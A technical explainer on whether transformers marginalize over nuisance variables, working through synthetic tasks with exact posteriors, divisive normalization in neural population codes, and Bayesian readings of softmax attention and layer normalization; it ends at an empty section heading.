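# Testing whether transformers marginalize over nuisance variables, using synthetic tasks with known posteriors

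## What does it mean to marginalize out a nuisance variable?

Marginalization removes an unwanted unknown from a probability calculation by averaging over the values it might take. Bayesian inference, the practice of revising the probabilities of unknown quantities as observations come in, requires this step whenever the observations depend on more unknowns than the one of interest. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, encounter this situation constantly, because the next word of a text depends on many things about which the earlier words give only partial evidence. It is hard to establish whether a transformer really does the averaging, and which of its parts do it. The cleanest evidence comes from small artificial tasks for which researchers can compute the right answer exactly.

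Beck, Latham and Pouget (2011), in *Marginalization in neural circuits with divisive normalization*, introduce marginalization with the example of a drive to the airport at five in the afternoon. The driver wants to know how long the trip will take, which depends on traffic she cannot see yet and does not care about for its own sake. Suppose, for illustration, that a jam has probability 0.3, and that the trip takes more than an hour with probability 0.60 in a jam and 0.05 otherwise. Her risk of a trip longer than an hour is then 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215. If she assumed normal traffic because it is more likely, she would put the risk at only 0.05 and would miss flights more often than she expected.

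Beck and colleagues list several tasks that involve the same calculation, including odour recognition, visual tracking and object recognition. They proposed that neural circuits perform it with the help of divisive normalization, which divides each unit's activity by a pooled measure of the activity of many units. Transformers contain similar divisions, which raises the question of whether those divisions also help with marginalization.

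Some notation is needed. The target variable s is the unknown quantity that the task asks about, here the driving time. The nuisance variable n is an unknown quantity that affects the observations but that nobody asks about, here the traffic. The observations are x. A posterior is the set of probabilities of an unknown quantity given x, and the joint posterior p(s, n | x) gives a probability to every combination of s and n. Marginalization sums the joint posterior over the nuisance variable:

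p(s | x) = Σₙ p(s, n | x)

If n varies continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Physicists use that form to carry known systematic uncertainties through to a result, as the course notes in Nuclear TALENT's *Nuisance parameters and marginalization* explain. An equivalent way of writing the sum shows better what it does:

p(s | x) = Σₙ p(s | x, n) p(n | x)

Each term p(s | x, n) is the answer one would give if one knew n. The weights p(n | x) are the posterior of the nuisance variable, so they change with the evidence. For example, a radio report of an accident would raise the weight on the jam. Treating n as a nuisance is therefore different from ignoring it. Lee and Ma (2021), in *Point-estimating observer models for latent cause detection*, define nuisance variables as ones that do not bear directly on the observer's decision but that the observer must still account for.

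### A hidden sign and cues of unknown reliability

In a smaller example, a hidden sign s is + or − with equal probability. An observer sees a sequence of cues, each of which reports the sign correctly with probability n. This reliability is either 0.9 or 0.6, with equal probability, and is the same for every cue in a sequence, but the observer does not know which value it has. Given s and n, the cues are independent. The target is s, and the nuisance variable is n.

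Deneve (2012), in *Making Decisions with Unknown Sensory Reliability*, studied a similar problem, choosing between two alternatives when the quality of the evidence is unknown, and described a "chicken and egg" difficulty. An observer needs to know the reliability to determine how fast to accumulate evidence and how much to require before deciding. In the cue example, the observer has to use the same few symbols to infer both the sign, from their majority, and the reliability, from how much they agree.

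Suppose the cues read +++. There are four combinations of sign and reliability, each with a prior probability of 1/4.

| Sign s | Reliability n | Probability of +++ under this combination | Joint posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.9 | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.722 |
| + | 0.6 | 0.6³ = 0.216 | 0.214 |
| − | 0.9 | 0.1³ = 0.001 | 0.001 |
| − | 0.6 | 0.4³ = 0.064 | 0.063 |

We marginalize out the reliability by adding the two rows for each sign. Averaged over the two reliabilities, the probability of +++ is (0.729 + 0.216)/2 = 0.4725 if the sign is + and (0.001 + 0.064)/2 = 0.0325 if it is −. The two signs are equally likely beforehand, so the posterior probability of + is 0.4725/(0.4725 + 0.0325) ≈ 0.936.

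Two shortcuts avoid the sum. The plug-in answer sets the nuisance variable n to its prior average, 0.75. The two probabilities are then 0.75³ = 0.4219 and 0.25³ = 0.0156, and the answer is 0.4219/(0.4219 + 0.0156) = 0.964. The best-guess answer sets n to its most probable value given the observations. When all three cues agree, the higher reliability has a posterior probability of 0.730/1.010, or 0.72, so the observer sets n = 0.9 and gets 0.729/0.730 = 0.999.

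All three methods choose +, so a test that scored only the choice could not tell them apart. Their confidence differs, with odds of about 14.5 to 1 for the marginalized answer, 27 to 1 for the plug-in answer and 729 to 1 for the best-guess answer. Nearly all of the remaining doubt comes from the last row of the table, where the cues are poor and all happen to be wrong. The best-guess answer ignores that row. The plug-in answer uses an average reliability, but it still understates the chance that all the cues are wrong because it cubes the average error rate instead of averaging the cubes. The result, 0.25³, is less than half the correct value of 0.0325.

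Averaging with the wrong weights is another mistake. If the observer works out the answer for each reliability, getting 0.999 and 0.771, and gives both the prior weight of one half, the result is 0.885. This is too low, because the agreement between the cues makes the higher reliability more likely.

The best guess can also err towards underconfidence. For the cues ++−, the disagreement makes 0.6 the more probable reliability, so the best-guess answer is 0.6, below the marginalized answer of 0.682. The plug-in answer is 0.75.

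Using a best guess is a serious alternative to marginalizing, since people may well reason that way. Lee and Ma showed ten subjects dots on a screen, which stood for pigeons in a park, and asked whether an invisible feeder had attracted some of them. A fully Bayesian observer must average over every possible location of the feeder and over all 2ᴺ ways of dividing N pigeons into attracted and unattracted ones. The largest displays had 15 pigeons, which can be divided in 32,768 ways. As N grew, the subjects reported a feeder more often even when there was none, which contradicts the fully Bayesian model. Models that used a single value of at least one nuisance variable fitted the data better.

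The formulas suggest why committing to one division could produce false alarms. In one of these models, the observer keeps only the division that makes the observed positions most likely. The candidates include the division in which no pigeon is attracted, which predicts the positions exactly as well as the no-feeder hypothesis does. The evidence for a feeder can therefore never be weaker than the evidence against it, and the observer can compensate only by shifting the decision threshold.

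### The output that minimizes the training loss

Which of these answers should one expect from a trained network? Language models, and most of the small transformers that researchers train on artificial tasks, learn by minimizing cross-entropy loss. Let y be whatever the network has to predict from x, and let q(y | x) be the probability that the network assigns to it. The loss is the average of −log q(y | x) over training examples. Hold x fixed, write p(y | x) for the true probabilities, and the average over y splits into two parts:

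−Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x) + Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)]

The first part on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how uncertain y remains once x is known and does not depend on the network. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the network's. Because log z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q(y | x) = p(y | x) for every y. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs p(y | x) for each x that occurs in training.

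That distribution is the posterior predictive, the probability of y given the observations with every hidden variable averaged out:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, s, n) p(s, n | x), summed over s and n

If y is the sign, the optimal output after +++ is the marginalized answer, 0.936. If the network has to predict the next cue instead, the optimal prediction averages over both the sign and the reliability, which gives a probability of 0.803 for another +.

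Neither the loss nor the labels include the reliability. The averaging over reliability comes from how the training data are sampled. Among all training sequences with the cues +++, about 72% have reliable cues and 28% have poor ones, and the sign is + in 93.6% of all these sequences. A network that matches these frequencies has to output 0.936, regardless of what it represents about reliability.

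Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, give this derivation for networks that read a whole dataset and predict one masked label. They add that the match is exact only if some setting of the network's parameters can express the true distribution. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove the same result for a general family of tasks. They point out that it holds for any architecture, so it doesn't establish whether a given one can represent or learn the optimum. The result also assumes unlimited data and an optimizer that finds the minimum, and it doesn't constrain the network's predictions on inputs that never occur in training.

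At +++, the expected loss is 0.344 bits for the marginalized answer, 0.358 for the plug-in answer and 0.614 for the best guess. A network that gave the best guess would have a much higher loss than one that marginalized, but a network that gave the plug-in answer would have a loss only 0.014 bits higher. A training loss that has flattened out close to its minimum is therefore weak evidence that the network marginalizes.

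Natural text does not even allow that comparison. Producing text is arguably a problem of hidden variables throughout. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) observe in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* that the next token (a word or part of a word) may depend on abstract variables for which the earlier tokens give only indirect evidence. The joint distribution of those variables and the text is unknown, so nobody can compute the posterior that a language model should have. Long contexts also hardly ever recur, so the experimenter sees one continuation where estimating p(y | x) would take thousands. Without that estimate, the experimenter cannot separate the entropy in the loss from the model's own error. Agarwal and colleagues add that large models are too entangled with their training data for anyone to tell inference from memorization.

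This is why researchers use known-posterior tasks, which are synthetic tasks whose correct posterior can be computed exactly. Agarwal and colleagues call them "Bayesian wind tunnels". Small transformers come close to the exact posterior on several of them.

Even if a network's outputs matched the posterior perfectly, they wouldn't show how the network computed them. With three cues, the posterior depends only on how many of them are +, so it takes just four values: 0.064, 0.318, 0.682 and 0.936. A network could store these in a lookup table, follow the two reliabilities separately and add up the results at the end, or compute some other formula that gives the same values. Telling these methods apart requires looking inside the network. Lee and Ma similarly point out that a Bayesian model can describe people's behaviour "as if" the brain performed the calculation without showing that it does.

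### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token, which in the example is a single cue, into a vector of d numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Let hₜ be the residual stream at position t. One block of the network makes two additions to it, the first from an attention layer and the second from a feed-forward layer:

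hₜ ← hₜ + Attention(LN(h₁), …, LN(hₜ))

hₜ ← hₜ + FF(LN(hₜ))

LN stands for layer normalization. In this arrangement, known as pre-norm, each layer takes a normalized copy of the stream as input, while the stream itself keeps its original scale. Agarwal and colleagues used it in transformers with six or nine blocks and about 2.7 million parameters. Mohammadpour and Franke used it in much smaller transformers, with two blocks, a stream 16 numbers wide and 4,051 parameters.

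Attention moves information between positions. Let uⱼ = LN(hⱼ) be the normalized copy at position j. Softmax attention computes a score for each earlier position and for the current one, exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum:

score(t, j) = (Q uₜ) · (K uⱼ) / √m

weight(t, j) = exp(score(t, j)) / Σᵢ exp(score(t, i))

Attention output at t = O Σⱼ weight(t, j) V uⱼ

Q, K, V and O are learned matrices, m is the dimension of the vector Q uₜ, and the vectors V uⱼ are the value vectors that the layer averages. Each such set of matrices is an attention head, and a layer may add the outputs of several heads. The weights are positive and sum to one, as probabilities do, but they are weights on positions in the sequence, and the formula does not make them probabilities of the values of n. Because of the division, the average of three identical value vectors equals a single one of them,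 which matters for counting evidence.

The feed-forward layer works on each position separately:

FF(u) = W₂ φ(W₁ u + b₁) + b₂

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned, and φ is a simple nonlinear function of one number, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The layer does not divide by pooled activity.

Layer normalization does. It centres an activation vector, divides it by its standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling:

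LN(h)ᵢ = γᵢ (hᵢ − μ) / σ + βᵢ

Here μ is the mean of the d numbers in h, σ is their standard deviation (with a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero), and γᵢ and βᵢ are learned. If every number in h doubles, the output stays almost the same, so the layer that reads it gets the direction of the centred vector but almost no information about its length.

After the last block, the network normalizes the stream once more, and a final matrix converts it into one score for each possible token. A softmax over these scores gives q(y | x). In the example, scores of log 0.4725 for + and log 0.0325 for − would give + a probability of 0.936. This last softmax can do the division by 0.505 in Bayes' rule, but an earlier part of the network must already have summed over the two reliabilities.

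Probes and ablations help researchers find out which part. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's activations. For instance, Agarwal and colleagues used linear probes to predict the entropy of the exact posterior from the residual stream. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace part of the network, such as one attention head, and check how the output changes.

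## Why might softmax or layer normalization carry out marginalization?

The idea that division could help with marginalization comes from a theory of how groups of neurons represent probabilities. In *Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes*, Ma, Beck and colleagues (2006) started from the fact that a neuron in the cortex fires a different number of spikes each time the same stimulus appears. They argued that this variability is useful because each stimulus makes some patterns of spikes more likely than others, so a single pattern determines a posterior over stimuli by Bayes' rule. A probabilistic population code is a pattern of activity read in this way.

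Let fᵢ(s) be the average number of spikes that neuron i fires for stimulus s. This function is the neuron's tuning curve. If the actual counts rᵢ follow independent Poisson distributions, the log posterior is

log p(s | r) = Σᵢ rᵢ log fᵢ(s) − Σᵢ fᵢ(s) + log p(s) + constant

When the tuning curves cover the range of stimuli evenly, the second sum is nearly the same for every s. With a flat prior, the remaining sum is linear in the activity, because each spike from neuron i adds the same curve, log fᵢ(s), to the log posterior. Doubling every neuron's spike count doubles this sum and narrows the posterior. Ma and colleagues call the height of the hill of activity its gain, g, and show that it is proportional to the precision 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the posterior.

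For bell-shaped tuning curves of width w, *Probabilistic Interpretation of Population Codes* writes out the result:

log p(s | r) = constant − (R / 2w²)(s − m)²

Here R is the total number of spikes, and m is the average of the neurons' preferred stimuli, weighted by their activity. The precision is R/w². The paper presents this formula as a limitation, since such a posterior can only have one peak and is usually so narrow that it amounts to a single value. Ma and colleagues' general version allows tuning curves of other shapes, and therefore other posteriors.

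The code makes it easy to combine evidence. If two populations respond to independent cues about the same stimulus, adding their spike counts neuron by neuron multiplies the two likelihoods, and precisions of 4 and 12 combine to 16. Ma and colleagues prove this for "Poisson-like" noise, whose covariance grows in proportion to the gain. Noise of fixed variance is not Poisson-like. They also simulated more realistic spiking neurons, with two input layers that encoded slightly different stimulus values. The mean and variance in the output layer stayed close to the Bayesian values at every combination of gains they tried.

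### Why adding two uncertain quantities calls for a division

Ma and colleagues illustrate uncertainty with a hiker who can jump 2 ± 0.4 m and comes to a stream 1.9 ± 0.5 m wide. The quantity she cares about is the margin, her jump minus the width. Any given margin can arise from many combinations of jump and width, so finding its probability means summing over them:

p(margin = s) = ∫ p(width = b) p(jump = s + b) db

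The width is a nuisance variable here. If the two errors are independent and Gaussian, the margin has a mean of 0.1 m and a variance of 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 m², since variances add. Its standard deviation is 0.64 m, so she has about a 44% chance of landing in the water.

The same rule holds for sums as for differences. A population code carries precision, however, and precision is the reciprocal of variance. If two quantities have precisions g₁ and g₂, the precision of their sum is

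1 / (1/g₁ + 1/g₂) = g₁g₂ / (g₁ + g₂)

For precisions of 4 and 12, this gives 48/16 = 3. The result is lower than either input, as expected, because the sum of two uncertain quantities can't be more certain than either one.

Dividing the product of the gains, g₁g₂, by the pooled gain, g₁ + g₂, gives the correct answer, which neither a weighted sum of the gains nor the product alone can do. If g₁ stays at 4 while g₂ rises from 12 to 1,200, the correct answer rises only from 3 to 3.99, and it never passes 4 however large g₂ becomes, whereas a weighted sum would keep growing. Doubling both of the original gains should double the answer, from 3 to 6, but it quadruples the product.

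Marginalizing therefore needs a division because of how the code represents probability. If activity were proportional to probability, marginalizing would take only addition, and combining evidence would take multiplication. When the log posterior is linear in activity, combining evidence takes addition, but marginalizing is harder.

### The network of Beck, Latham and Pouget

Beck and colleagues built networks that multiply pairs of activities (a quadratic nonlinearity) and then apply divisive normalization. Such a network can perform a coordinate transformation, such as finding an object's direction relative to the head, which is its direction relative to the eye plus the direction in which the eye points. Suppose one population represents the object's direction relative to the eye, with 1, 2 and 1 spikes from neurons preferring −10°, 0° and 10°. Another represents the eye's direction,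 with 3, 6 and 3 spikes from neurons preferring 10°, 20° and 30°. The spike totals are 4 and 12, and the spike-weighted mean directions are 0° and 20°.

The network multiplies every activity in one population by every activity in the other. Each product goes to the output neuron whose preferred direction is the sum of the two preferred directions. The network then divides everything by the pooled activity, 4 + 12 = 16.

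| Preferred direction relative to the head | Sum of products | After division by 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 10° | 12 | 0.75 |
| 20° | 18 | 1.125 |
| 30° | 12 | 0.75 |
| 40° | 3 | 0.1875 |
| Total | 48 | 3 |

The output has the right mean, 20°, and the right total, 3. This result is exact for bell-shaped tuning curves of equal width, because the outputs always add up to R₁R₂/(R₁ + R₂). Without the division, the mean would still be 20°, but the total would be 48, which overstates the precision sixteenfold. As with the cues of unknown reliability, testing only the best estimate would miss this error.

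The results of Beck and colleagues depend on two assumptions about neural variability. One is a constant Fano factor, which is the variance of a neuron's spike count divided by its mean. Ma and colleagues cite cortical values between 0.3 and 1.8 and say that the exact value does not matter if it stays constant as the gain changes. The other assumption is that tuning curves are gain-invariant, so that changing the image contrast, for example, multiplies every curve by a common factor c without changing its shape. In the formula for the log posterior, log c fᵢ(s) equals log c + log fᵢ(s), and the term containing log c is the same for every stimulus. The posterior over s is then the same at every contrast, so the code removes this nuisance variable without division. If contrast changed the shape of the curves, a decoder would have to infer the contrast too.

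Beck and colleagues simulated coordinate transformations, the tracking of moving objects, and problems with several competing causes for one observation, such as the odours in a mixture. Tracking alternates between marginalizing and combining evidence. Suppose the network's estimate of an object's position has precision 4, and the object then moves by an uncertain amount with precision 12. Marginalizing out the old position leaves a precision of 3. Adding a new observation with precision 5 raises it to 8.

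Beck and colleagues describe their networks as near-optimal for "some of the more common marginalizations". Latham (2010), one of these colleagues, gives a natural way to measure this in the slides *Probabilistic inference in networks of spiking neurons*, where the goal is to minimize the KL divergence between the true posterior given the input activity and the posterior that the output activity encodes. A language model's loss exceeds its minimum by the same divergence. Latham also requires the output to be a "pure code" that carries only information about the target, which cross-entropy training does not require.

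These derivations and simulations show that cortical circuits could marginalize in this way, but Beck and colleagues say only that the brain might do so. The number of products also grows quickly with the number of uncertain quantities. If 100 neurons encode each quantity, adding two quantities takes 10,000 products and adding three would take a million. The division is not necessary in practice, since *Marginalization in Random Nonlinear Neural Networks* reports that a simpler network of sigmoid units can do essentially the same job.

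Softmax attention could in principle compute the precision formula. If two positions have scores log 4 and log 12, their weights are 1/4 and 3/4. With a value of 12 at the first position and 0 at the second, the output is 3. But some earlier layer would have to compute the logarithms of the precisions and put each precision in the right place, which the architecture doesn't guarantee.

### Dividing out a shared scale

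Divisive normalization also has a quite different statistical justification, in which overall activity is itself the nuisance. In an image, the response of a visual filter depends on a local feature, such as how reflective a surface is, and on a global one, such as contrast. *Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields* describes how Schwartz and Simoncelli modelled responses as products of the two and interpreted normalization as a way of "explaining away" the global feature. A Gaussian scale mixture is a model of this kind:

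xᵢ = n uᵢ

The uᵢ are independent local features, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The scale n is a nuisance variable that all the responses share. If n were known, one would recover each feature as xᵢ/n. Since it is unknown, the best estimate of uᵢ under squared error averages over it:

E[uᵢ | x] = xᵢ E[1/n | x]

The responses themselves provide the evidence about n, because a large scale makes all of them large together. For one convenient prior (an inverse-gamma distribution for n²), the average has a closed form:

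E[uᵢ | x] = C xᵢ / √(b + Σⱼ xⱼ²)

So in this model the exact average over the scale is a divisive normalization. The constant b comes from the prior, and C depends on the prior and the number of responses. The constant b keeps weak inputs from being scaled up to full size. If every response doubles, the estimate rises by 26% when Σⱼ xⱼ² equals b, but by only 0.4% when the sum is a hundred times b.

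Martos and seven co-authors (2025) tested whether a network would learn such a division through training. They used variational autoencoders, which learn hidden variables that could have generated the inputs, along with a recognition network that infers those variables from each input. In a version with an explicit scale variable, the scale came to correlate with image contrast, and the other variables became less sensitive to contrast. The recognition network also showed several signatures of divisive normalization. They also report that response variability fell, as it is known to do with normalization in the brain. This reduction was absent in a standard autoencoder, which also showed flawed inference. These results are empirical, but they don't concern transformers, and the experimenters built the shared scale into the model.

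Even in the brain, the division has rival explanations. *Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields* derives it from noise that grows with the signal. That paper predicts that the division acts on each input before the inputs combine, whereas in Schwartz and Simoncelli's model it acts afterwards. It also matters which responses share a scale. *Statistical Models of Linear and Nonlinear Contextual Interactions in Early Visual Processing* argues that simple models of division by a local surround treat visual context too narrowly.

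Layer normalization resembles the scale-mixture formula with b close to zero. It divides its input by the input's standard deviation, without a prior or posterior over scales, so in effect it discards the scale instead of averaging over it. The two operations can still give the same output in a special case. If the scale-mixture model holds and every order of magnitude of n is equally plausible beforehand, then b is zero and the averaged estimate is proportional to xᵢ/√(Σⱼ xⱼ²). Layer normalization computes this apart from the centring, and its learned rescaling can supply the constant. When some scales are more plausible than others, a very weak input should stay weak, but layer normalization still brings it up to standard size.

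The bigger difficulty is that the overall size of a vector means different things in the two theories. In a population code it carries the precision and must be preserved, whereas in a scale mixture it is the nuisance variable and must be removed. Layer normalization (before its learned rescaling) turns both sets of activities in the coordinate example, (1, 2, 1) and (3, 6, 3), into (−0.71, 1.41, −0.71), though the second population has three times the precision. A transformer could avoid this loss by storing precision in the direction of the vector, for example by keeping another component at a fixed size. Then (1, 2, 1, 10) and (3, 6, 3, 10) remain different after normalization. I therefore expect the analogy with Beck and colleagues to fit layer normalization poorly, unless the model has learned such an arrangement.

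### An attention head that marginalizes exactly

For softmax attention there is a construction that needs no analogy with neurons. Suppose each position that a head can attend to stands for one possible value of the nuisance variable n. Let the score of that position be log p(x, n), the log of the joint probability of the observations and that value, and let its value vector hold p(s | x, n). The softmax turns these scores into the posterior of n:

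weight on n = p(x, n) / Σₙ′ p(x, n′) = p(n | x)

The output averages the value vectors with these weights, which gives the marginalized answer, p(s | x). For the cues +++, the joint probabilities are 0.1825 for a reliability of 0.9 and 0.07 for a reliability of 0.6. Dividing by their sum, 0.2525, gives weights of 0.723 and 0.277. The answers for the two reliabilities are 0.999 and 0.771, and their weighted average is 0.936, the correct value of p(s | x).

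The head marginalizes only if its scores are on the right scale. If the scores are all equal, the weights are one half each and the output is 0.885, the result of averaging with the prior weights and not using the evidence about reliability. Doubling the correct scores gives 0.969, and multiplying them by larger and larger numbers pushes the output towards 0.999, the best-guess answer, which uses only a single value. Adding the same number to every score does not change the output.

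A dot product of a query and a key can produce such scores if the positions stand for combinations of sign and reliability. For example, the query can be (number of + cues, number of − cues, 1), and the key for a positive sign and a reliability of 0.9 can be (log 0.9, log 0.1, log ¼). The other three keys follow the same pattern. For +++, the dot product with this first key is 3 log 0.9 + log ¼, which is the log of the joint probability of the cues and that combination. The softmax then reproduces the joint posterior, 0.722, 0.214, 0.001 and 0.063. With values of 1 for the positive sign and 0 for the negative one, the output is again 0.936.

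The construction shows that attention can marginalize, but it assumes that the positions hold hypotheses about the sign and the reliability, whereas the positions in a real sequence hold cues. It also assumes that the cues have already been counted. An attention head needs help with this counting, for example from information about position, because the average of identical value vectors is the same however many there are.

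### When attention weights are posterior probabilities

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives the condition under which attention weights are posterior probabilities. He introduces a hidden variable J, the position that supplies the relevant information. The weights are the posterior of J when each score equals the log prior of that position plus the log likelihood of the query, up to a constant that all positions share.

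Ordinary attention scores meet this condition under a particular model. Suppose that, if position j is the source, the query q is a Gaussian vector centred on the key kⱼ with variance σ² in every direction. The log likelihood is then

−|q − kⱼ|² / 2σ² = q·kⱼ / σ² − |kⱼ|² / 2σ² − |q|² / 2σ²

leaving out a constant. The last term is the same for every position, so it cancels in the softmax. The middle term penalizes long keys, and it cancels only if all keys have the same length and the prior is uniform, or if the prior favours long keys by exactly enough to compensate. With σ² set to the square root of the key dimension, what is left is the standard attention score.

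The output is a posterior mean if two further conditions hold. Given the query, keys and values, each value vector must equal the average of what its source would supply. Conditioning on the values must also leave the source probabilities unchanged.

Chedid warns that a structural resemblance between attention and Bayesian averaging does not make the weights posteriors. His own proposition holds for any finite set of keys, since one can always choose the prior that makes the key lengths cancel. Even a head with random, untrained matrices therefore computes posterior probabilities under some model of this form. Whether the data follow that model is an empirical question.

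It also matters which variable the model sums out. *Attention* (2023) derives self-attention as a posterior expectation over an unobserved link that specifies which token connects to which. For Chedid, the variable is the source position. Neither variable is the reliability of the cues, so a head could average correctly over links while the network still gave the plug-in answer for the sign.

*An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability* (2022) more directly addresses hidden variables of the task itself. It treats softmax attention as an estimator that weights each stored value by how well its key matches the query. As the sequence grows without limit, the output converges to the conditional mean of the values given the query, and the paper concludes that attention approximately captures the posterior of the hidden variable. Because the derivation is about very long sequences,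 it gives little guidance about three cues, where the choice between marginalizing and its shortcuts makes a large difference.

Even with correct weights, a network can make the wrong prediction if it averages representations and then predicts, instead of averaging predictions. Chedid's example has two equally likely values, −1 and 1, and a later step that squares its input. Averaging before squaring gives 0, while averaging the squares gives 1. The same problem arises in the reliability example if the value vectors hold log odds instead of probabilities, which would be natural in a network whose final softmax takes scores as input. For +++ the log odds are 6.59 for the higher reliability and 1.22 for the lower. With the correct weights they average to 5.10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.994 instead of the correct 0.936. To get the right answer, the network has to average probabilities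 and then take the logarithm, a step that a feed-forward layer could approximate.

Large weights don't always matter much either. Chedid notes that if two positions have the same value vector, moving weight from one to the other leaves the output unchanged. After the cues +−, both reliabilities give a probability of 0.5 for a positive sign, so any weights on them produce the same answer, and we can't use that sequence to test whether the weights are right.

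### Normalizing is not marginalizing

Much of the confusion over softmax comes from the fact that Bayes' rule with a nuisance variable contains two different sums:

p(s | x) = Σₙ p(x, s, n) / Σₛ′ Σₙ p(x, s′, n)

The sum over n marginalizes by combining the two reliabilities separately for each sign. For +++, this leaves 0.236 for + and 0.016 for −. The sum over s′ then adds these two numbers to get 0.2525, and dividing each by this total normalizes them, so the probabilities of the two signs add up to one. A network can normalize without marginalizing, because a transformer's final softmax makes the output probabilities sum to one even when the network computes the plug-in answer.

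*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) illustrates how easily the two come apart. In its account the attention softmax only routes information, like a lookup table, and the Bayesian computation happens in the feed-forward layer, through a sigmoid (a softmax over two options). The sigmoid combines two beliefs m₀ and m₁ about the same yes-or-no variable:

m₀m₁ / (m₀m₁ + (1 − m₀)(1 − m₁))

The denominator sums over the two values of the target, so this division normalizes. The rule is exact when the two beliefs rest on independent evidence, but cues that share an unknown reliability are not independent. On its own, each + cue gives a belief of 0.75 that the sign is positive. Combining two of these beliefs gives 0.9, and adding the third gives 0.964, which is the plug-in answer. To do better, the network would have to apply the rule separately for each reliability, or otherwise keep track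 of how the cues depend on one another.

In the exact attention construction, too, the head marginalizes by taking a weighted sum of the value vectors, not by dividing by the softmax denominator. The division comes first and turns p(x, n) into p(n | x). Without the division, the head would output p(x, s), which is 0.236 for + and 0.016 for −. These have the correct ratio of 14.5 to 1, so if a later layer took their logarithms, the final softmax would still turn them into 0.936 and 0.064.

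## Can a network marginalize without any division?

The precision formula g₁g₂/(g₁ + g₂) contains a division, but a network can approximate its values without dividing anything. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Weighted sums of such units give functions made of straight pieces, and with enough pieces these can follow a smooth curve closely. With g₁ fixed at 4, for example, two units already give a rough copy of the correct precision, 4g₂/(4 + g₂):

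0.5 max(0, g₂) − 0.375 max(0, g₂ − 4)

This expression is exact when g₂ is 0, 4 or 12, and at 8 it gives 2.5 instead of 2.67. Outside that range it fails badly, giving 151.5 instead of 3.99 at g₂ = 1,200.

Ordinary training can find good approximations of this kind, as Orhan and Ma (2017) showed in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*. For every task, their networks had a single hidden layer of ReLUs, usually 200, which was recurrent in the one task that required memory. No hidden unit multiplied activities or divided by pooled activity. In classification tasks, the only division was the normalization in the final sigmoid, which turned the output into a probability. Networks for tasks with a continuous answer had a linear output and so contained no division.

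The inputs were Poisson spike counts from populations of simulated neurons. A gain multiplied each population's average response and varied from trial to trial, so some inputs were much more reliable than others. The training targets were only the correct answers, such as the true location or class, with no posterior or other measure of uncertainty. Classification networks minimized cross-entropy, and the others minimized squared error, which is lowest when the output is the posterior mean.

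### Seven main tasks and two measures of error

The tasks come from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. Most have nuisance variables besides the gain. The last column of the table shows how much the number of hidden units would have to grow if the number of input neurons increased tenfold, calculated from the slopes that Orhan and Ma fitted.

| Task | What the network reports | What it must average over | Growth in hidden units |
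|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate transformation | Direction relative to the head | Ways of splitting it into eye direction and direction relative to the eye | 3.6 times |
| Stimulus demixing | Which of four odours are present | Their concentrations | 2.2 times |
| Cue combination | A location, from two cues | The gains | 1.8 times |
| Kalman filtering | The current value of a drifting signal | Its earlier values | 1.6 times |
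| Causal inference | Whether two measurements have one source | The position of each source | 1.5 times |
| Binary categorization | Which of two overlapping classes an orientation belongs to | The true orientation | No clear change |
| Visual search | Whether a target is among four items | Its position and the identity of the distractors | No clear change |

For continuous answers, Orhan and Ma used the fractional RMSE, the percentage by which the network's root-mean-square error exceeds that of the exact posterior mean:

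100 × (RMSE of the network − RMSE of the posterior mean) / RMSE of the posterior mean

The classification experiments measured error by fractional information loss, which is the average KL divergence between the exact posterior and the network's output, divided by the mutual information between the class and the input activity (how much the activity reduces uncertainty about the class, on average). The loss is 0% for a network that reproduces the posterior and 100% for one that always outputs the prior.

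Orhan and Ma describe the trained networks as near-optimal and report their errors for each task. To measure efficiency, they looked for the smallest hidden layer that came within 10% of the optimum, or 15% for visual search. In every task, the required size grew more slowly than the number of input neurons. The hand-built networks of earlier papers, including the dividing networks of Beck and colleagues, generally multiply pairs of activities, so a tenfold increase in inputs requires at least a hundredfold increase in units. Cue combination is the exception, since it needs only sums. For visual search, the earlier researchers had not managed to build a single network that solved the whole task.

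A 10% threshold is less strict than it sounds. If a network's RMSE is 10% too high, its mean squared error is 21% too high, and that excess is the mean squared distance between its answers and the posterior mean. Its answers therefore typically miss the posterior mean by √0.21, or 46%, of the error that no method can avoid. The classification measure has a similar weakness. In the three-cue example with unknown reliability, the information loss is about 39% for the best-guess answer but only about 4% for the plug-in answer, so a network could pass the 10% test on that problem without marginalizing correctly.

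### Training on a few gains and testing on many

In a second training condition, Orhan and Ma trained the networks on only a small part of the range of gains. For cue combination, the two populations always had the same gain during training, either the lowest (0.25) or the highest (1.25). The networks were then tested on all 25 pairs of five gains, including pairs in which one cue was five times as strong as the other. The networks generalized well beyond their training conditions in all the tasks. In a separate demonstration with higher gains, a network trained on only 50 examples had a fractional RMSE of 10.9%. It also shifted weight toward whichever of two conflicting cues became relatively more reliable, though the cues had always agreed during training.

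Orhan and Ma attribute this partly to the tasks. When both populations double their activity, the best combined location stays the same, so a network that has learned the answer at one overall gain has less to learn at another. They attribute the rest to how a particular architecture tends to behave outside its training data. No test used a gain higher than the highest one in training, so the results are compatible with an approximation that fails at larger inputs, as the two-unit formula does.

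### What the reference models already do

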